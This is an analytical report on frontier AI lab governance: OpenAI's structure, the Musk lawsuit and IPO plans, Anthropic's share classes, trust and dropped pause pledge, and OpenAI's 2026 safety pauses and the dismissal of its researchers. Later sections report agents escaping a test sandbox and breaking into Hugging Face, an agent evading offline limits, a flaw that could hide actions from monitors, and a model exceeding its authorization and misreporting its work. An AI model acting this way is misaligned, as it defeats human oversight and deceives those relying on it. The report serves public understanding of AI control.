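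Weissman was speaking as the new terms took effect, so they had no record yet. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had added safeguards. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. The memorandum requires the company to publish a report on its mission every year but does not require the committee to publish its decisions. The clearest documented use of the nonprofit board's powers against the company's leadership is still the dismissal of Altman in 2023. The board could already choose directors then, so the new terms add little to the power it used to dismiss him and nothing to its leverage over staff and investors.

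### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, wanted the court to undo the change of form. He claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI "stole a charity," and asked for more than $130 billion to go back to the nonprofit and for both men to lose their posts (Gold and Delouya 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, which had created a great deal of value for the nonprofit (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

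On 18 May 2026 nine jurors took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict. As The Decoder (2026) pointed out, the verdict form required the jurors to stop after answering the questions about time limits. OpenAI won, but no court has therefore decided whether its leaders broke a promise to donors, or how far a nonprofit may go in turning itself into a business.

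Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He could not do so at once because other claims in the case were still open, so he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the part he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, an article by Chinese lawyers covering events up to August 2026, reported that the judge had not granted one and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. xAI's appeal in July concerns a different lawsuit, over trade secrets (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

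The remaining claims are mostly about competition. Musk and xAI allege, among other things, that OpenAI restricted its investors from backing its rivals. If they are right, OpenAI was imposing conditions on its investors as well as accepting them, which a company can do only when investors are eager to invest in it. The judge doubted these claims because competition in AI is fierce, but asked for fuller arguments. She also sent the whole dispute to a mediator.

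### The postponed share listing

A stock-market listing would give OpenAI access to far more money and let early investors and employees sell their shares. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, a week after Anthropic announced the same step (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026)). Under the 2025 terms, public shareholders would not choose the directors, but they could sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and pay staff in stock.

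IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027* reported that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, favored listing in 2027 while Altman pushed for 2026. The two jointly called talk of friction "ridiculous." Morningstar's *OpenAI missed multiple revenue targets* took the denial as a sign that the report was nearly accurate, but a false report would presumably have drawn the same denial. Later, advisers recommended waiting, and Altman reportedly would not list at a valuation below $1 trillion. SoftBank had been counting on the listing, and its shares fell 13% in a day on news of a delay, according to The Decoder. Altman then said that OpenAI would not list in 2026. In November, Brockman said the company would go public when the time was right (Ryan, in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*).

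Meanwhile, private money had become harder to raise. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that by 1 December it wanted up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to join. OpenAI had also moved its listing to the first half of 2027. Anthropic had raised more than $100 billion on the stock market in November, though at a lower valuation than it had first hoped.

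### Does the need for capital override everything else?

Sceptics of the AI companies would see all this as proof that only profit-maximizing companies can stay at the frontier. Frontier models cost so much, they argue, that only big technology companies and large investors can pay for them, and these will not fund a developer that might hold back a finished product for altruistic reasons. A cautious company must then behave like a greedy one or lose its money, chips and staff to a competitor that does. If so, it hardly matters who wins an argument inside the company, because the winner must still raise the next round of funding. OpenAI's lawyers made a milder version of this argument in court, saying that advanced AI needed so much funding that a more commercial structure was necessary (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*).

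Much of OpenAI's history supports those who doubt that a developer's charter will hold when capital is at stake. OpenAI created the for-profit arm when donations fell short, and removed the profit cap when investors made billions of dollars in funding conditional on its removal. Each change brought in money and weakened a restriction OpenAI had imposed on itself. The nonprofit kept control only because two public officials had legal power over the company.

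But the argument is mistaken, because a condition for getting money is not the same as a goal. The economist Armen Alchian observed in 1950 that competition eliminates firms that make losses, but that a firm can survive without maximizing profit. OpenAI makes no profit and survives because investors expect one, and their expectations leave it some room to pursue other goals.

The size of that room depends on the price. An investor who wants 15% a year and plans to sell after three years needs the company's value to grow by a factor of 1.15³, or about 1.52. If she expects OpenAI to be worth $2 trillion by then, she can invest at a valuation of up to about $1.3 trillion (ignoring new shares OpenAI might issue in the meantime).

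| Valuation at which she invests | Value she needs after three years | Share of the expected $2 trillion that caution could cost before she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| $852 billion (March 2026) | $1.30 trillion | 35% |
| $1.25 trillion (sought in December 2026) | $1.90 trillion | 5% |
| $1.4 trillion (sought in September 2026) | $2.13 trillion | None; she refuses already |

The $2 trillion and 15% figures are invented, but the point does not depend on them. A company can act more cautiously if it accepts a lower price for its shares. This costs the existing owners money, and some will mind more than others. Employees with shares lose savings, and SoftBank's own share price suffers. Altman, who has said he holds no direct equity, loses less money but perhaps some prestige. A safety researcher may think the added caution is worth the loss. The need for capital therefore gives the factions another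 reason to disagree.

OpenAI's need for so much money also came from its own decisions. In its most recent quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, against $567 million at Anthropic, according to figures relayed by Exame. These losses include payment in shares, so they don't show how much cash either company spent. Even so, OpenAI lost more than twenty times as much as Anthropic, though their models rank similarly. Anthropic concentrates on business customers, while OpenAI is also paying for consumer chatbots, robotics and its own chips. OpenAI calls this a long-term bet that needs heavy investment early on, and it told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times its forecast for 2026. The bet may succeed, but people inside OpenAI could have chosen differently before the company signed the contracts.

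The investors' behavior is the other evidence against the strong claim. In 2026 they committed $122 billion to OpenAI, whose directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions. If investors funded only companies that looked certain to maximize profit, that requirement should have deterred them. Sceptics have a good reply, that investors expect the directors never to act on it. To settle the matter, we would need to see how OpenAI's next funding round went after the committee halted a profitable release against management's wishes, and the public record contains no such case.

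The claim is therefore strongest when money is short, as Cyert and March's idea of slack suggests. In March 2026 OpenAI could probably have accepted a three-month delay and explained it to investors afterwards. In December it was still raising the last part of a smaller round and faced large computing bills, so a safety team's request for the same delay would have met much more resistance from the people raising money.

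## Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and public shareholders

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first company devoted to frontier AI to list its shares. It raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from technology companies that bought shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The total was more than five times the size of the round of up to $20 billion that OpenAI was then giving investors more time to join. The buyers received a claim on Anthropic's future profits but very little say in running the company, because it had divided most of the decisions that shareholders normally make between an independent trust and its seven founders.

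### Five classes of shares

In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, the company describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
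| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders, one share | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. Shareholders ordinarily choose all the directors, even in a public benefit corporation, so Anthropic gave the trustees a special share to elect a gradually increasing number of them, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained. In late 2023 the trustees had chosen one of the five directors, and they now choose four of seven. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Their chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. According to Anthropic,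 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, has joined them.

Critics wonder whether these trustees are the right people. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees in 2023 included Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. A trustee can probably choose good directors without being able to evaluate a model. But a trustee who suspects that the directors are neglecting a danger needs a way to find out, and the company's managers control most of the information.

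Anthropic justifies the founders' share by calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." They are chief executive Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, the president and board chair; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. They have stayed together since leaving OpenAI and have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. At the offer price each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion, so a founder who keeps the pledge still has about $4 billion that depends on the share price. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* objected that public shareholders must rely on the founders' stewardship because they cannot vote to change it.

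Some of the largest investors have no vote. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, bought the $26 billion of private shares. *Anthropic-IPO*, an article on the German site finanzen.net, reported that these were all Class N. Google and Amazon each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Their influence comes instead from the chips and data centers that Anthropic needs.

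Anthropic told investors that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

### How seven founders cast one vote

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority decides how the LLC votes. Any four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, although some decisions need a larger majority, according to Libnanews's account of the final prospectus.

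The share's votes vary in proportion to the Class A votes. If Class A holders have *a* votes in total, Founder LLC has *a* × 0.501 / 0.499, or about 1.004*a*. With 1,000 million Class A votes, it has 1,004 million. If Anthropic issues 200 million more Class A shares, Founder LLC's votes rise to 1,205 million, so new Class A shares never dilute its majority.

Suppose that four founders want someone on the board, and the other three founders and every public shareholder oppose her. Founder LLC's 50.1% of the vote is enough to elect her. The four can also vote their own Class A shares, which carry about 1.6% of the total vote per founder, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so she would get 56.5%. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reported that all seven founders together own about 10% of the company, so these four would own only about 6%.

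If all seven founders vote yes or no, one side will have a majority, but if one founder left, the remaining six could tie. Without a majority, and subject to a quorum, Founder LLC generally splits its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. If 60% of Class A votes favor a proposal, Founder LLC also casts 60% of its votes for it, so the proposal gets 60% of the total. When the founders lack a majority, the Class A holders, who include the founders, would thus decide the outcome.

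Dario Amodei cannot direct the share alone. If each of the other six founders voted independently and was equally likely to vote either way, he would be on the winning side about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if his vote didn't count. If he and Daniela always voted together, they would win about 81% of the time, because they would need only two of the remaining five votes. The founders probably agree far more often than this calculation assumes, because they have worked together for a decade.

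As founders leave, fewer people direct the same 50.1%. Six members would still need four votes for a majority, but five or four members would need three, and three members would need only two. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, another 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. The whole process lasts about a year and a half. Unless another rule applies, the last one or two founders would presumably direct the full 50.1% until then.

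After that, Class A holders would elect the three directors whom the trustees don't choose. But they could not replace the board quickly. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, says the directors would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Companies once used such staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, and many have since abandoned them because they make directors less responsive to shareholders. But Anthropic has often said it fears powerful AI falling into the wrong hands.

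### Who can change the trust's powers

How secure the trust is depends on who can change its powers without its consent. The rule that applied before the listing is better documented than the current one.

Anthropic described the trust as an experiment from the start and allowed large supermajorities of shareholders to change it over the trustees' objections. Under the old charter, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, holders of 85% of all votes, excluding the trust's own, could approve a change. A change could also pass with separate approval from half of the Series A shares, issued in Anthropic's earliest large funding round, and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. An automated fact-check on Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* adds a third requirement, approval from 75% of the founders' voting shares, which would have given the founders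 a veto over this second method. The Series A investors also had a veto over it, and Jaan Tallinn, who led their round, also funds AI safety groups.

Outsiders found the old charter hard to interpret. The version of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* on the forum LessWrong adapts an earlier post suggesting that the trust might be powerless. But it reads another clause as saying nearly the opposite, that the Class T share lasts until the trustees choose to convert it and that Anthropic cannot disempower them while it exists. It calls this reading crazy. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement, which Fortune called a "kill switch."

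The listing changed who holds that power. Public shareholders can have at most 49.9% of a general vote, so they cannot amend anything in one while the founders oppose it. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That would explain why Anthropic created a separate class of employee shares that votes on only a few matters. His summary does not give the majority needed among employees, and Libnanews says only that the trust's share has its own conditions for amendment. If Anthropic had kept the 85% threshold for a general vote, the founders, who have about 61% of the vote when they vote together, would need roughly 61% of the remaining votes.

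Anthropic says its provisions for ending the Class T share are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." Even if someone who cared nothing for the mission acquired that share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

There is a good case for letting someone overrule the trustees. Shareholders don't elect them, and Parallax, an unsigned and not very consistent website, says they choose one another. A few mistaken trustees could do a lot of damage at a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Requiring both founders and employees to agree to an override is also safer than leaving the decision to investors, who care mostly about returns.

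But it makes the trust weakest when founders and staff are united, which may be when an outside check matters most. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the employees sided with the chief executive within three days. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given a similar coalition the formal power to win. OpenAI's staff lacked that power and had to threaten to quit instead. Anthropic's employees may be more committed to safety than OpenAI's were, though many of them now own publicly traded shares.

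### Could the trustees dismiss Amodei?

During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. A spokesperson told TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even after it had chosen three of the five directors.

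This is accurate but incomplete, because directors can dismiss a chief executive and the trustees now choose most of the directors. Four directors could vote Amodei out, and trustees who wanted him gone could replace any of the four who disagreed. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen there too. The extra step makes a sudden dismissal less likely, because the trustees would first have to persuade or replace directors who also have duties to shareholders, and people would probably notice.

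The table shows how many people each of the main decisions requires.

| Decision | Who decides | Smallest group that can carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose or remove four of the seven directors | The trustees | Presumably a majority of the trustees |
| Choose the other three | General shareholder vote | Four founders |
| Defeat a merger at a shareholder vote | General shareholder vote | Four founders |
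| Dismiss the chief executive | The board | Four directors |
| Change the trust's powers | Founders and employees, on Mowshowitz's reading | At least four founders, and enough employees |
| Train or release a model | Management, unless the board intervenes | Possibly the chief executive |

Only the last decision, which matters most for safety, may be in one person's hands. The trustees cannot stop a training run themselves. If they thought one was too dangerous, they would have to get the directors to order a halt, possibly by electing new directors.

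Those directors would also have to consider Anthropic's bills. According to the article on finanzen.net, the company has promised about $452 billion in payments by the end of 2030, almost all for computing power and infrastructure, which averages around $106 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate, so it has to keep growing quickly to meet these commitments. For now it has plenty of what Cyert and March called slack. At the end of September, before the listing, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what it owes over the following year. If revenue disappointed, a three-month delay would be much easier to afford in 2027 than in 2029.

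### The pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reported that the new version dropped Anthropic's promise to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

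The best argument for the change, which also applies to Magma, is that a pause helps only when it removes more risk than careless competitors add in the meantime. If a pause cuts the company's own risk of causing a catastrophe from 2% to 1% but competitors add 1.5% while it waits, the total risk rises, yet the old pledge still called for a pause. As Parallax points out, a strict ceiling also gives a company a reason to find that its model is still just below it.

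But the new policy has a similar weakness. Anthropic now judges how far ahead it is and how careless its competitors are, and it will be under the most pressure to judge in its own favor when the race is closest. The unconditional pledge also gave the safety team a rule to cite. Without it, people who want a pause have to win an argument about competitors with the company's leaders, and Allison's account of routine suggests that they will win less often.

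Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, put the rewrite on a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. He also criticized a second framework, which the company wrote for legal compliance, because it contains nothing binding about models that Anthropic uses only internally. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei replied at length, listing decisions that had lost Anthropic money or caused it trouble, including delaying its Mythos model, supporting SB 53, quarreling with the Pentagon over surveillance and weapons, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions had substantial downsides for Anthropic, though he thought other considerations had forced it to make several of them. Amodei's examples are good evidence against the view that Anthropic only maximizes profit, but they don't replace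 the pledge, because none of them commits the company to stop training a model in future.

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published a statement called "MisAnthropic," which accused Anthropic of winning people's confidence as a safety-focused company while retreating from its commitments. Nobody disputes that Anthropic withdrew the pledge. The signatories included Oliver Hart, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on contracts, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the competing developer xAI. Some signatories want AI development to slow down and others want it to go faster, so they would presumably disagree about what Anthropic should have done instead.

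Earlier versions of the policy had left changes to the board, which was supposed to consult the trust. The trustees' advice, if they gave any, is not public. Parallax dates the trust's majority on the board to 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, became a director. If that date is right, Anthropic dropped the pledge before the trustees had chosen most of the directors. Anthropic has not restored the pledge since they gained that majority.

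### Amodei's essay and the prospectus

In September 2026, two months after signing the similarly named employee statement, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the summary in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), he argued that the industry must slow its improvement of frontier models, and he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. He was not hopeful about going much further. He wrote that democracies feel they must keep a lead over China, and he thought the higher forms of global agreement were unlikely.

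The prospectus appeared six weeks later. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models help build better models, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. He also concluded that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. Using outside evaluators is the only part of the essay's program that Anthropic will carry out without the rest of the industry.

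These documents can be consistent, although some critics treat their apparent contradiction as proof of bad faith. A company could believe both that everyone should slow down together and that slowing down alone would achieve nothing, just as governments have built missiles while negotiating treaties to limit them. But a company that only wanted to look responsible would write the same two documents, because asking for a joint slowdown commits it to very little until the others agree.

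Anthropic warned investors that its mission might cost them money. It said its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests," and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported a warning that the company might delay or abandon opportunities. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), it also cautioned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight. Lawyers put such warnings in a prospectus partly to prevent shareholders from later suing over undisclosed risks, so the warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic expects to give up much revenue. Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much as possible like a normal business.

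Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter test of such commitments, which requires a named person who decides, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. Permanent access for evaluators would let outsiders see more and complain sooner, though, as they point out, evaluators at most developers today can warn or publish but cannot stop anything. The trust also fails the test, because the public record contains no case of the trustees removing a director or of directors halting a model at the trustees' request.

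Amodei published the essay under his own name. The trustees can choose directors and give advice, but those powers did not oblige him to consult them before he made a promise on the company's behalf. Rosenbacke and colleagues report how Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis reacted to the essay, and mention no reaction from the trustees. The chief executive set the policy, and the trustees who formally oversee him had no visible part in it, as Krasner would have expected.

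### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

On 8 September, days before the essay, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and said that the companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race toward self-improving systems. NDTV reported that month that he left before his equity had vested.

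People sympathetic to the companies questioned how spontaneous this was. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a hostile commentary, follows David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, in arguing that Coxon's message spread through an existing network of advocacy groups. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the resignation about 18 minutes before he announced it, and within half an hour several professional advocates had shared his posts. Someone had clearly prepared the publicity, as people who resign in protest often do. That doesn't make his warning false, and the commentary concedes that no document shows any funder directing it. Its stronger point is that Coxon revealed nothing new about Anthropic. When WIRED asked him whether the company was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet," so his warning was a prediction of what competition would do to it.

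Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its alignment methods, endorsed the warning 83 minutes after Coxon posted it. He kept his job after saying that the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10% and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Hirschman predicted that the most worried people leave first, which seemed likely at a company whose founders nobody can remove. His prediction fits Coxon but not Hubinger, perhaps because they did different work. A pretraining researcher who thinks the race is reckless makes models more powerful every day he stays, while a safety researcher with the same opinion can believe that his work makes them less dangerous. Hubinger could also complain in public without leaving, and Anthropic's chief executive was himself about to say that the industry was moving too fast. Employees who can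 speak freely have less to gain by resigning, although most of Anthropic's staff also had a financial reason to stay until the listing.

Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei all thought that the frontier was advancing too quickly, but they disagreed about whether working at a leading developer makes the outcome better or worse. In Bendor and Hammond's terms, this looks more like a conflict of belief than of interest. Better tests of the models would not settle it, because the answer depends mostly on what competitors would do without Anthropic.

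Outsiders got two quite different answers that autumn about how dangerous Anthropic considers its technology. Hubinger gave a probability of human extinction, while Anthropic's prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

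## OpenAI in 2026: paused training and dismissed safety researchers

Evan Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic after saying publicly how dangerous he thought its work was. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had pushed the company to work more closely with outsiders on safety. OpenAI says their opinions had nothing to do with the dismissals. In its favor, the company had paused training of its newest models twice since August and had just called off a release because of its safety test results.

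### What people at OpenAI knew before the break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for information they needed for a task, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

Engineers had seen some unauthorized traffic in May. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, report that the engineers did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI rebuilt a service that the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting. As in Allison's example of Pearl Harbor, people received a warning but continued their routine. The engineers seem to have treated the traffic as a fault to repair.

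On 29 October Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats gave a less forgiving account in a letter to Altman. They wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and that executives had replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the lawmakers took this from *The New York Times* and complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar. If they are right, routine cannot explain the failure, because executives heard the warning and put the schedule first. But the account has been relayed several times, and it names neither the employees nor the executives.

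On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the July incident to its new monitors, they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. An incident that engineers have already studied is easier to catch, so the replay probably overstates how well the new monitors work. The result still supports the two employees, since it suggests closer monitoring could have given OpenAI more than a day to step in.

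### Two pauses

Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

The September pause went further. On 20 September an agent in training got past the restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models.

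During the pause, OpenAI tested its defenses by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. The company fixed what they found and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said that none of the escape routes the agents found was both easy to use and hidden from its monitoring.

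The pause must have been expensive, because much of OpenAI's computing power costs the same whether or not a model is training on it, and that month the company was asking investors for $30 billion. But OpenAI alone decided that 11 days were enough, and outsiders had no chance to object, because it did not announce the restart until 23 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study whether people can keep AI systems under control, published results from a review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several new vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training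 had been running again for four weeks when Casar's group asked OpenAI on 29 October to keep its pause in place until independent oversight existed.

### The release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its tool for programmers. On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the plan. In tests the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission, relied on outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done.

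Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on telling users about its work. OpenAI had been trying to make its models less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and had to choose between more persistence and more restraint. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quoted her as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

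This is close to what the safety team at Magma would have hoped for. The model fell short of the threshold on the company's test, and the company did not launch it. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, does not appear in these accounts, so the ordinary procedure may have been enough to stop the launch.

However, customers would also have noticed the model's faults. A programming tool that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did is a poor product as well as a hazard. The decision is therefore little evidence of what OpenAI would do with a popular model that worried only its safety team. The delay was also short. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November.

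### Whether people can still read a model's reasoning

Since late 2024 the leading models have written out their reasoning, which developers call the chain of thought, before they answer. It lets people check what a model was trying to do, and OpenAI's researchers used it to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody designed it as a safety measure, and a change in how companies build models could remove it.

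Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper asking the industry to preserve it. Their co-authors included Jasmine Wang and senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Balesni, Korbak and Wang later joined OpenAI's safety staff. The fullest account of what happened to them there is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which also ran in *Hindustan Times* as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

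In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing designs for models that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to pursue such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that stop people from seeing the scratchpad. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt after OpenAI authorized the two to speak.

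A limit of this kind needs several companies to accept it at once. Suppose there are two equal developers, and either one would take business worth 3 from the other by adopting the opaque design alone. Each adoption also raises the risk of a disaster, which both companies count as a loss of 2. Whatever its competitor does, each company gains 1 by adopting (3 − 2). But if both adopt, neither gains business from the other, and each loses 4 from the added risk. The numbers are invented, but an executive who reasoned this way could sincerely support an industry-wide limit and still approve the opaque design for his own company.

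Pachocki said publicly that he wanted to prevent a race toward models that nobody can monitor, and that models were already becoming harder to monitor. Korbak had been studying why this had happened with OpenAI's own Astra models, so the two men seem to have agreed on the danger. But Balesni's approach required frequent conversations with people outside the company about how companies design their models, and such conversations can look like leaks.

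### How much METR should see

OpenAI's leaders agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face incident, but people familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that the scope of its work caused friction. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing OpenAI's intellectual property, according to the company. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak the main technical contact for it. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs.

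Glaese had been head of alignment before her promotion, so the dispute did not simply divide safety staff from everyone else. Her concern was also common in the industry. In October, when Anthropic announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, it told its own staff not to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks. A design can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and each additional person who knows it makes a leak more likely.

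Korbak argues that some safety questions depend on the design itself. An evaluator can read the scratchpad of today's model without knowing how the model works inside, but needs to know something about the next architecture to judge whether its scratchpad will still be informative. Companies are therefore most likely to withhold the information that bears on Balesni's proposal. Even the October review of OpenAI's safeguards was incomplete, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. IT之家's *三名被解雇的 OpenAI 安全研究员否认泄密，怀疑因推动 AI 透明度被针对*, a Chinese news report, put the redacted share at nearly half without giving a source.

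### The dismissals

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused." Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

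The table gives the researchers' accounts of what OpenAI told them, from their interviews, their posts and the letter by Korbak and colleagues.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Readable reasoning; contact with METR | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are normal security practice |
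| Mikita Balesni | Tests of alignment; the industry-wide proposal | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-led work on the formal case that a model is safe | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |

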